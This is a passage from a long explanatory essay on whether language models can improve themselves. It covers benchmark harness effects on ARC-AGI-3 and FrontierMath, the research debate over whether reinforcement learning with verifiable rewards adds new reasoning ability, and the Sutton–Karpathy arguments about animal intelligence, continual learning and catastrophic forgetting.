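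TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two scores come from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", much more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW concludes that the 99.9% is the score of a model and harness combined, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without a harness built by Nvidia and cleared every level with it.

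The standard score is better for comparing models, because every company's model plays under the same conditions. The higher score better measures whether current AI can learn an unfamiliar game, because any developer can use the features behind it, and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The gap between the scores shows how much a model's learning within a task depends on keeping its own reasoning. Recall of training data doesn't explain the gap, because neither harness includes any information about the games.

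With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. The result is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have seen. It does not fully settle how intelligent Astra is by Chollet's definition, which also takes into account a system's prior knowledge and experience. Astra's training included far more text than any person has read, and may have included practice on many similar games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

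### Leaked and faulty questions

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, protects against recall by using unpublished mathematics problems. The hardest, in Tier 4, are meant to be research-level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last remaining problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98% and says the model has also helped to solve open problems.

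The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 Tier 4 problems, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit, so the early scores may have been too low. But the corrections cannot explain much of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could score on any of them, a score of 5% on the whole set would be less than 9% on the sound problems.

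Faulty questions, such as the impossible river crossings, generally make models look worse than they are. So do automatic graders that fail to find a correct answer in a model's text, a problem that Singh and colleagues encountered in earlier work. Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, makes models look better than they are. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. The most likely explanation is that the models had seen some of the 2024 questions or their solutions in training.

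Keeping questions secret is only a partial remedy, because whoever runs the models on them has to see them, and developers can still train on similar problems. An error in the answer key can sometimes reveal a leak, since a model that gives the same wrong answer has probably seen the key, and one that gives the correct answer probably has not.

Every test described here also needs an answer key or a definite goal, set before the model begins. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, which have no such key.

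## What reinforcement learning adds

An answer key can be used to train a model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the scores come from a program that checks the model's answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

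### From a score to new weights

The best-known public example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without the usual training on examples of good answers.

For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. A verifier gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then computes an "advantage" for each solution,

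A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, then goes on to other problems.

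Nobody has to write or rate a solution. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the resulting reasoning behaviour as arising spontaneously. A well-known example is backtracking, where the model abandons an approach and tries another. However, other researchers soon found backtracking in models without this training, which helped start the dispute.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that every advantage is zero if all eight solutions are wrong, so the model learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

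### Why written steps help

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process the tokens of a text in parallel. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it has to carry out long calculations in the text it writes.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists which cups someone swaps. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would take about ten rounds for a thousand swaps. But a long enough list would need more rounds than the network has layers, unless there is a faster method, which most theorists doubt. If the model instead writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

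Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much such steps can add. Without them, a transformer cannot solve every problem like the one with the cups, or always tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets. Letting the number of steps grow with the logarithm of the input's length helps little, if at all. If the number grows in proportion to that length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states. If it can grow as any polynomial in that length, such as the square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

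The negative results depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures about computation, and assume that the network's numbers have limited precision. The positive results assume small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens. Both kinds of result concern what a network could do with ideal weights, which training may never find. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still put transformers without a chain of thought in the same small class.

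The theorem explains why a model benefits from learning to use a longer chain of thought. But it applies equally before and after reinforcement learning, since a pretrained model has the same layers and can also write out steps, so it does not settle whether the reasoning in that chain is new. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding the answer is not enough to ensure that the steps contribute to it.

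### Counting attempts

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem, researchers let it try many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose that a test has two problems and the base model, the one before reinforcement learning, solves each of them 2% of the time. After training, the model solves one 60% of the time and the other never.

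| Attempts (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Training has made the model fifteen times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model does better when both are given 35 or more attempts. A user who wants one answer would choose the trained model, while someone with a reliable verifier and plenty of computing power might prefer the base model.

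In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared base models of up to 32 billion weights with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

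Yue and colleagues also found that the base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as accurately as it predicted the more typical of its own. They concluded that the base model could already do this reasoning and that training had only made it easier to sample. But this check covered only two problems, and it averaged predictability over all the tokens in a solution, so a solution could look typical even if it depended on a few tokens that the base model would rarely generate.

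A model given many attempts could get some answers right by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 256 random guesses per problem would find the right answer to about 23% of them. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems. The model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 school problems that it rarely got right. They also found the crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

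*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that counts a solution only if another model judges its reasoning correct. The trained model did well on this measure, though it showed no improvement on Minerva. Guessing therefore probably explains part of the base models' success in mathematics, but can't explain the whole crossover.

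### A few different choices

The crossover has also appeared in newer models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the base and trained models were nearly equal, at 61.6% and 61.4%.

Yue and colleagues' conclusion is often called "sharpening", and Zhang and colleagues tested a literal version of it. They sampled from the base model in a way meant to raise each solution's probability to the fourth power, so that a solution twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. On an easier test, this recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model. On AIME, it did no better overall than always taking the base model's most probable token. Reinforcement learning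 therefore does more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences.

They then ran the two models together. The base model wrote the text, but they replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. Some of the replacements prompted a check. In one solution, after the base model had added up two totals, the trained model's "Wait" led it to check for double counting. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%, so the timing of checks seems to matter more than the habit of checking.

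At 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model alone. Its advantage over the base model was less certain, and running both models takes extra computing power. The result suggests that a model can keep most of what it learns from reinforcement learning while losing less variety in its solutions. Zhang and colleagues add that it does not prove the trained model found reasoning unavailable to the base model.

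### New skills from old ones

Nobody can be sure what a model learned about ordinary mathematics problems in pretraining, so several groups have invented tasks in which they control what the model knows before reinforcement learning.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine functions in new ways, including in longer sequences than it had trained on. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the crossover holds only where the base model is already good, which leaves little for training to add.

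*OMEGA* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, often with more than 69% accuracy, but that they usually failed when a problem required two of them together. The results may differ because *OMEGA*'s training problems never combined the two skills. Yuan and colleagues also found that rewarding a model only for single functions did not teach it to combine them. Training on combinations seems to help with more realistic problems too. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems did better on chains of three. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with four billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

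Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small network on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The network then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. Many problems were too long to solve one rule at a time, but the network could save tokens by combining rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". The reward depended on the final letter and a correct output format, so it did not directly reward combining rules.

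With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained network solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could confirm that most of the network's shortcuts were valid and that it reused them on later problems. They found a similar effect when a Qwen3 model simplified logical circuits. The pretrained network might have solved more of the string problems with a higher token limit, so reinforcement learning added a shorter procedure made from known steps, which is still a useful ability that the pretrained network practically never showed.

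The shortcuts became common only late in training, overtaking single rules at about the 12,500th iteration. This lends plausibility to another reply to Yue and colleagues, made in a 2025 paper on a method called ProRL. As Abdulsalam and colleagues describe it, the paper argued that prolonged training can make a model solve problems that its base model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. More training is not enough by itself, though, because Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as their own training went on.

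Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried the simpler method of training the network to imitate its own successful solutions. The network improved faster at first but then levelled off. A solution can reach the right answer despite containing an invalid step, and imitation trains the network to repeat that step. Reinforcement learning also uses failed solutions, so it discourages steps that appear more often in wrong solutions than in right ones.

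There is less evidence that rewards can produce an entirely new method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Each method suited one of two kinds of problem. A model taught both methods learned through reinforcement learning which to use, and reached at least 95% accuracy on longer problems. Models taught only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none developed the other. Similarly, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects and could combine features it had learned separately. In that study, the model's success stayed near zero on kinds of motion that needed a different approach.

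### When training can add something

By late 2026, researchers had begun asking when reinforcement learning adds new abilities rather than whether it does. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains when models had 128 attempts at each problem, but only if pretraining had not already covered the task well and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This reconciles much of the evidence, because Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers heavily.

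Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests measuring before training whether the model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete one. If it can do both, training makes its successes more frequent. If it can carry out the steps but almost never puts them together, rewards may have nothing to reinforce, and the model may first need examples of complete solutions. If it cannot carry out the steps, it has to learn them first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but still failed to improve because no complete solution appeared during training.

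*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on problems that applied four string functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. A short period of training on combined solutions raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, accuracy reached 48% after training on combined solutions and 61% after reinforcement learning.

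Cai and colleagues used a similar approach in mathematics. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher model's worked solutions to just twenty of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Models can therefore get past the limit that Yue and colleagues found, but here they needed a teacher's solutions to do so.

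Almost all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, and much of it from artificial tasks. The leading companies do not release the base versions of their best models, so when an OpenAI model solved an open mathematics problem in May 2026, outsiders could not check how often its base model would have solved it.

### A fixed ceiling or a moving one

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an automated process in which each round builds on the results of the last. Under this definition, the process may use verifiers and other models but not continuous human supervision. Reinforcement learning with a verifier can run automatically, but whether each round can build on the last depends on which side of the dispute is right.

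If training only makes existing solutions more likely, a model that learns from its own successes can improve only up to a limit set by its base model. At best, it will learn to solve on the first attempt whatever the base model could solve in many, and further rounds will add nothing. This limit comes largely from human writing, which is close to the objection to language models raised by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. But the limit may be far above current performance. Zhang and colleagues' base model solved about three times as many AIME problems in 256 attempts as their trained model did in one, so even such training would still have a lot of room to improve the model.

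If training can also combine skills, it can raise the limit on what a model can solve. Suppose a model knows four steps and can join two steps correctly 5% of the time. A problem that needs all four steps requires three joins, so the model will solve it about once in 8,000 attempts, and a group of eight attempts will almost never include a correct solution. Now suppose training on two-step problems makes the model 90% reliable at producing each pair. The four-step problem then requires two familiar pairs and one new join, so the model solves it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4%. A group of eight attempts will include a correct solution about 28% of the time, which is enough for the model to learn from.

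For this to continue, each round needs new problems slightly beyond what the model can do, and a verifier that can check the answers. People usually choose the problems, though some systems now generate their own. In the experiments so far, models have exceeded their earlier limits by combining steps they already knew. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models never learned a method they had not already seen, however much they practiced this way.

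## Animal intelligence as a lower grade and as the standard

People who doubt that language models can improve AI often compare them with animals, in two opposite ways. Some say that a model only associates one thing with another, as an animal does, while a person reasons. Others object that a model, unlike an animal, does not learn from whatever happens to it.

### Association and reason

In his *Monadology* of 1714, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described a dog that runs from a stick because it remembers an earlier beating. He thought that such memory imitates reason, which consists in knowing necessary truths, such as those of mathematics. He wrote that people behave as animals do in three quarters of their actions. For instance, they expect daylight tomorrow because it has always come before, and only an astronomer expects it on the basis of reason.

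Later writers have drawn the line elsewhere. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that animals respond to relations they can perceive, such as two shapes being the same, but that only humans reason about abstract roles, as when they see that a password does for an account what a key does for a lock. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people differ from animals in that they can create explanations. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, argues that general intelligence begins at a threshold that humans have crossed and language models have not. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro quotes a 2023 essay by Noam Chomsky and two colleagues that puts the models on the animal side, in a "prehuman or nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution".

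Language models meet some of these criteria better than others. Mathematics, Leibniz's example of what animals cannot do, is among the things the models do best. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition method for astronomical tables and journal citations, which looks at least a little like applying an abstract role in a new setting. Deutsch's criterion is harder to meet. The network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly had learned to do so without an explanation, since it had nothing like Newton's law inside it.

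The contrast also underrates animals. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks and use one tool to fetch another. Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched a trained bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. They then rolled the closest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen the trained bee move, so they were not merely copying. Gilestro studies insect cognition and acknowledges a professional stake, but the experiment is hard to describe as simple association.

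### Brains and culture

Ruthenis's threshold would matter a great deal for self-improvement, because a model below it might get better at everything it practised and still never be able to do research alone. People had brains like ours for a very long time before anyone built a rocket. This weakens the most obvious argument for a threshold, which is that people build rockets and no other animal comes close. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from 2026, the investor Alfred Lin says he doubts that the human brain has evolved much in 10,000 years. Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer, agrees that it is "fundamentally the same machine". But the stock of knowledge that each generation inherits has grown.

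In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, that nobody could work it out alone. Young hunters copy their elders and perhaps make small adjustments, and the method improves over many generations.

Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn mathematics, so culture cannot be the whole explanation. Something about the human brain lets people absorb culture on this scale. Humans may have crossed a threshold, or they may have more of what other apes already have, together with language. Sutton thinks people differ from other animals only in degree, and that language and culture add big advantages. This is unsettled, so the human case is weak evidence that language models would have to cross a threshold.

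If culture explains most of the difference, language models begin with much of the human advantage, because their training text is a record of human culture. But culture grows only if people learn new things and pass them on. Patel observes that every mammal can keep learning throughout its life and current AI cannot, while AI can solve hard mathematical problems that almost no animal can. Animals and AI therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale from association up to reason.

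### Sutton's squirrel

Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He accepted Henrich's account of seal hunting but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error, and language "a small veneer on the surface".

Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. He does not count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction does not influence which token comes. He also objects that a model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, whereas a model's weights stay the same when a conversation takes a turn it would not have predicted. This is what Sutton means when he says that models are never surprised.

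The alternative he favours is learning from a continuous stream of actions, sensations and rewards. A reward may come only after a long time, so the learner needs some way to tell whether it is making progress. Sutton's best-known answer is temporal difference learning, in which the learner estimates the value V of each situation and corrects the estimate as soon as the next situation arrives. In its simplest form the correction is

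V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, r is any reward received on the way and α is a small step size. For a chess player, V is the estimated chance of winning. If capturing a knight raises it from 0.5 to 0.7, the difference of 0.2 immediately reinforces the capture, long before the game ends. With α at 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.52.

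DeepSeek-R1's training, by contrast, applied one score at the end to every token of a solution, including those in any wrong turns. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls this "sucking supervision through a straw" in his conversation with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He says a person who has solved a problem thinks about which parts went well and which did not.

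Sutton's ideal agent also has a model of the world that predicts the consequences of its actions. The agent learns this model by comparing the predictions with what happens. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued for something similar. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed a system that predicts the next state of the world in abstract terms, without filling in every detail, and plans by trying out actions in its model before taking them. LeCun expects such a system to learn a great deal just by observing, while Sutton puts more emphasis on acting.

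Both of Sutton's complaints apply more to pretraining than to the training that follows it. Reinforcement learning with a verifier gives a model a goal and checks whether the model has reached it. When Patel brought up the mathematical olympiad, Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said that mathematics involves working out the consequences of known rules, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Most AI research is empirical in this sense, since nobody can deduce from axioms how a new training method will perform. Unlike seal hunting, though, its experiments run on a computer, which returns the results as text that an agent can read.

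Sutton's deeper reason for rejecting language models comes from the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods that build in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computing power. He wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". His favourite example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go without studying any human games and became stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo. In 2025 he and David Silver, who led the work on both programs, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which predicts that agents will come to learn mostly from their own experience.

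A counterexample is an agent Karpathy worked on at OpenAI, which was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started from random key presses and almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model. AlphaZero could start from random play because it had the exact rules of Go and could play as many games against itself as it needed. Where success is rare and each attempt takes substantial resources, imitation may be the only practical way to get an agent to the point where it can learn from experience.

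By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning, so he now has a commercial interest in the argument. His position had changed little. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though in practice people who value one neglect the other. Javed was more accommodating. He accepted any amount of pretraining and objected only to stopping the learning once people start using the model.

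Sutton also said no system in the field learns a model of the world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and video games. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models made of abstractions a system discovers for itself. He considers that ability "totally missing" in current systems and thinks every great change of scientific outlook depended on it.

### Karpathy's ghosts

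Karpathy thinks animals are the wrong comparison. The blog post *speaking with ghosts* quotes his October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, in which he says that current research "is not about building animals. It is about summoning ghosts". By ghosts he means imperfect replicas of people, distilled from documents people have written.

Karpathy's main argument is that animals get much of their ability from evolution. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error. That ability evolved over a very long time, through countless deaths. Karpathy told Patel that much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing, and he doubts that people use reinforcement learning for much beyond motor skills such as throwing. Nobody knows how to run evolution on a computer at that scale, so pretraining is the practical substitute.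 He calls it "crappy evolution" because it also produces something with enough built-in ability to learn from rewards.

Patel replied that evolution cannot have supplied much knowledge directly. He put the human genome at three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. The weights of a language model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. Evolution therefore seems to have found a compact procedure for learning, while pretraining stores a large number of facts. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks that pretraining gives models both facts and general methods of solving problems, and that the facts may hinder models that rely on them too much. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

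The pressures that shaped models explain their uneven abilities better than a ranking of minds would. In *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy compares these pressures with those that shaped animals. An animal has to cope with many different tasks in a dangerous world, and failing at any of them can kill it. A model has to imitate text, collect rewards on the problems its developers chose, and please users who are comparing it with another version. It isn't under the same pressure to be competent at every task, so it may be excellent at one and poor at another that seems easier, such as counting the letters in "strawberry".

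Karpathy nevertheless shared some of Sutton's doubts about the models' usefulness for research. In October 2025 he had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot from beginning to end. He had written his own routine for combining the results from eight processors, but the coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that they were "not very good at code that has never been written before", and gave this as a reason for expecting slower progress than people who predict an intelligence explosion do. GPT-4 showed a similar bias toward familiar sentences when it decoded ciphers.

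In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), a note on the interview, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that AI employees who learn continually were not about to arrive, but pointed out that very good coding agents already existed. Karpathy was also describing the models of 2025. Six months later, Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic's small training program run about 52 times faster. That test had a clear measure of success, so it does not show that newer models would leave Karpathy's unusual code unchanged.

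### A child's words and a model's tokens

Sutton and Karpathy also differ over how much their learners should need to be told. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child encounters, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard or read fewer than 100 million words. At three quarters of a word per token, Llama 3 was trained on more than 100,000 times as many words.

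LeCun has argued that this comparison leaves out most of what a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves have two million fibres between them and each carries ten bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

through the eyes alone. Fifteen trillion tokens at two bytes each come to 3 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this count the child has had over thirty times as much data as the model. But most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak without any of it. The visual data may explain why a child knows how objects fall. It is a poor explanation of how the child learns grammar from so few words, for which Karpathy's appeal to evolution seems more promising.

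The need for so much data is less of a handicap in some kinds of AI research than in others. An agent trying to speed up a small program can test thousands of variants in an afternoon. But a laboratory can afford very few full-sized training runs, so a model that has to learn from them would benefit greatly from learning as efficiently as a child does.

### Where a model can keep a lesson

People who say that a model cannot learn after training usually mean that its weights are frozen. A lesson can still be stored outside the weights, or developers can change the weights later.

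| Method | What changes | How long the lesson lasts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within the prompt | The model's input | Until the task ends or software cuts the text | Length of the input |
| Memory files | Notes that software adds to later prompts | Until someone deletes them | Holds only what the model can put into words and find again |
| Retraining on many users' data | Weights shared by all users | Until later training changes them | Slow, and one user's lesson may be lost among the rest |
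| Updating after each experience | The weights of one copy | Until later training changes them | Can damage old skills |

Learning within the prompt is more powerful than Sutton's remarks suggest. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights, so some of its behaviour did change in response to what happened, which Sutton said would not occur. Researchers do not fully understand the mechanism. Karpathy mentions a study of networks that fit a straight line to points given in the prompt. The study found signs that the networks were running something like a small training process in their layers.

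He compares the prompt to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel tried to quantify the difference. Llama 3's 70-billion-weight version has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per token of training text, but it sets aside about 320 kilobytes of temporary storage for each token in its prompt, some 35 million times as much. The ratio exaggerates how much more the model learns from the prompt, because a token chosen from a list of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, and the rest of the 320 kilobytes holds the model's elaboration of it. But the figures do help explain why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its prompt.

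When the task ends, the temporary storage disappears. Karpathy thinks people solve this problem during sleep, when the brain turns some of the day's events into lasting changes. Language models have no such stage. He imagines one in which a model reviews what happened, produces practice material from it and trains a small set of weights belonging to one user. Notes do part of this job, but they can't record knowledge that people can't put into words. For example, a skilled experimenter often cannot say exactly why a graph looks wrong.

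Javed described how brains can relearn even basic skills. Some people lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine anyone relearning to walk by consulting notes.

Some companies already update their models' weights after release. Cursor, which makes programming software, collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and periodically trains the model on all of it together. Javed counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because one person who wants to teach the model something has to compete with perhaps 100,000 others.

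### Why new lessons erase old ones

Updating the weights after every experience sounds simple, but a network uses the same weights for many purposes, and changing them for one can spoil another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network with just two weights is enough to show it. Let its output be

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

with both weights equal to 1. It has already learned that the input (1, 0) should give 1. Now it has to learn that (1, 1) should give 4, but its output is 2. Training divides the missing 2 equally between the weights, so that both become 2. The new answer is right, but (1, 0) now gives 2 instead of 1, and the network has lost what it knew. If only w₂ had been free to change, it would have become 3, and both answers would be right.

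Large batches reduce the problem by mixing old and new examples, so that training adjusts the weights to suit them all. An agent with only its own stream of experience has no such mixture. Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" and proposes giving every weight its own step size, which the network would learn along with everything else. Weights that support old skills would hardly change, like w₁ in the example.

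He also wants to prevent a network from losing its ability to learn. Ordinary training starts from random weights and gradually reduces their variety. An algorithm called continual backprop, which Sutton and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and further training determines which of them are useful.

These ideas are reasonable, but they are not a cure for large language models. Javed does not think developers could apply them to an existing model, because the network has to learn its step sizes while it learns everything else. They would have to train a new large model this way from the start. Sutton hopes to combine the two ideas into a much better learning method in the next couple of years. For now, "totally curable" is a forecast, and the person who made it has founded a company based on it.

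### Can anything count as genuine?

Sutton can name an ability that squirrels have and models lack, but other critics accept everything a model does and still say that it is not genuine reasoning. Gilestro calls this the mimicry trap. A critic starts out convinced that some kind of being cannot be intelligent, and when such a being does something intelligent, the critic calls it imitation and keeps the conviction. He sees the same pattern in Thomas Jefferson's judgment of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. Jefferson granted that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but denied that it could produce a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the arguments, not the moral situations.

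He proposes that critics say what a model would have to do before they would stop calling it mimicry. They must state their criterion before the results come in, and it must be measurable and count as evidence of intelligence in humans and animals too.

Gilestro also expresses the problem in terms of probability. Let G mean that a system is genuinely intelligent and let D be everything that anyone could observe about its behaviour and its internal workings. By Bayes' rule,

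P(G | D) / P(not G | D) = [P(D | G) / P(D | not G)] × [P(G) / P(not G)].

If being genuine makes no observable difference, D is equally likely either way and the first fraction on the right is 1. Someone who starts out 10% confident that a model is genuinely intelligent will stay 10% confident whatever the model does.

Sutton passes the test because he could propose an experiment to settle his objection: put an agent in a situation that contradicts its training, take away its notes and check a month later whether it still behaves differently. A squirrel would, but a language model with frozen weights would not. Gilestro lists objections that he considers legitimate if their supporters say what would settle them, including that a model's symbols have no connection to perception and that it has no goals that persist from one session to the next.

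Gilestro dismisses some of the other arguments too quickly. He applies his checklist to nine sceptical arguments and finds all of them unfalsifiable, which suggests that the checklist may be too easy to fail. One of the nine comes from a 2025 study in which language models agreed with experts about the credibility of news sources in 85–97% of cases, while ordinary people did no better than chance. The study still described the models as relying on word associations instead of reasoning. Gilestro sees a double standard, and the comparison with people does look unfair. But researchers could test the claim about word associations by rewriting a reliable source in the style of an unreliable one and seeing whether the model's rating changes.

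A sceptic can best answer in the same way, by using "not genuine" to predict that a performance will fail under conditions nobody has tried yet. Two of Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks seemed equally good at finding routes until forced detours made one of them fail. A critic who called that network's skill an imitation of navigation before anyone tried the detours would have been making a correct empirical claim. How a system works is good evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, so critics can fairly cite it as long as they say where they expect the system to fail.

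A lack of genuine understanding is a reason to expect self-improvement to fail only if understanding affects what a system can do. In that case, researchers can test for it, and a model that passes has whatever the work requires. Understanding that has no such effect may still matter for other questions about machines.

### Learning in one model or across many

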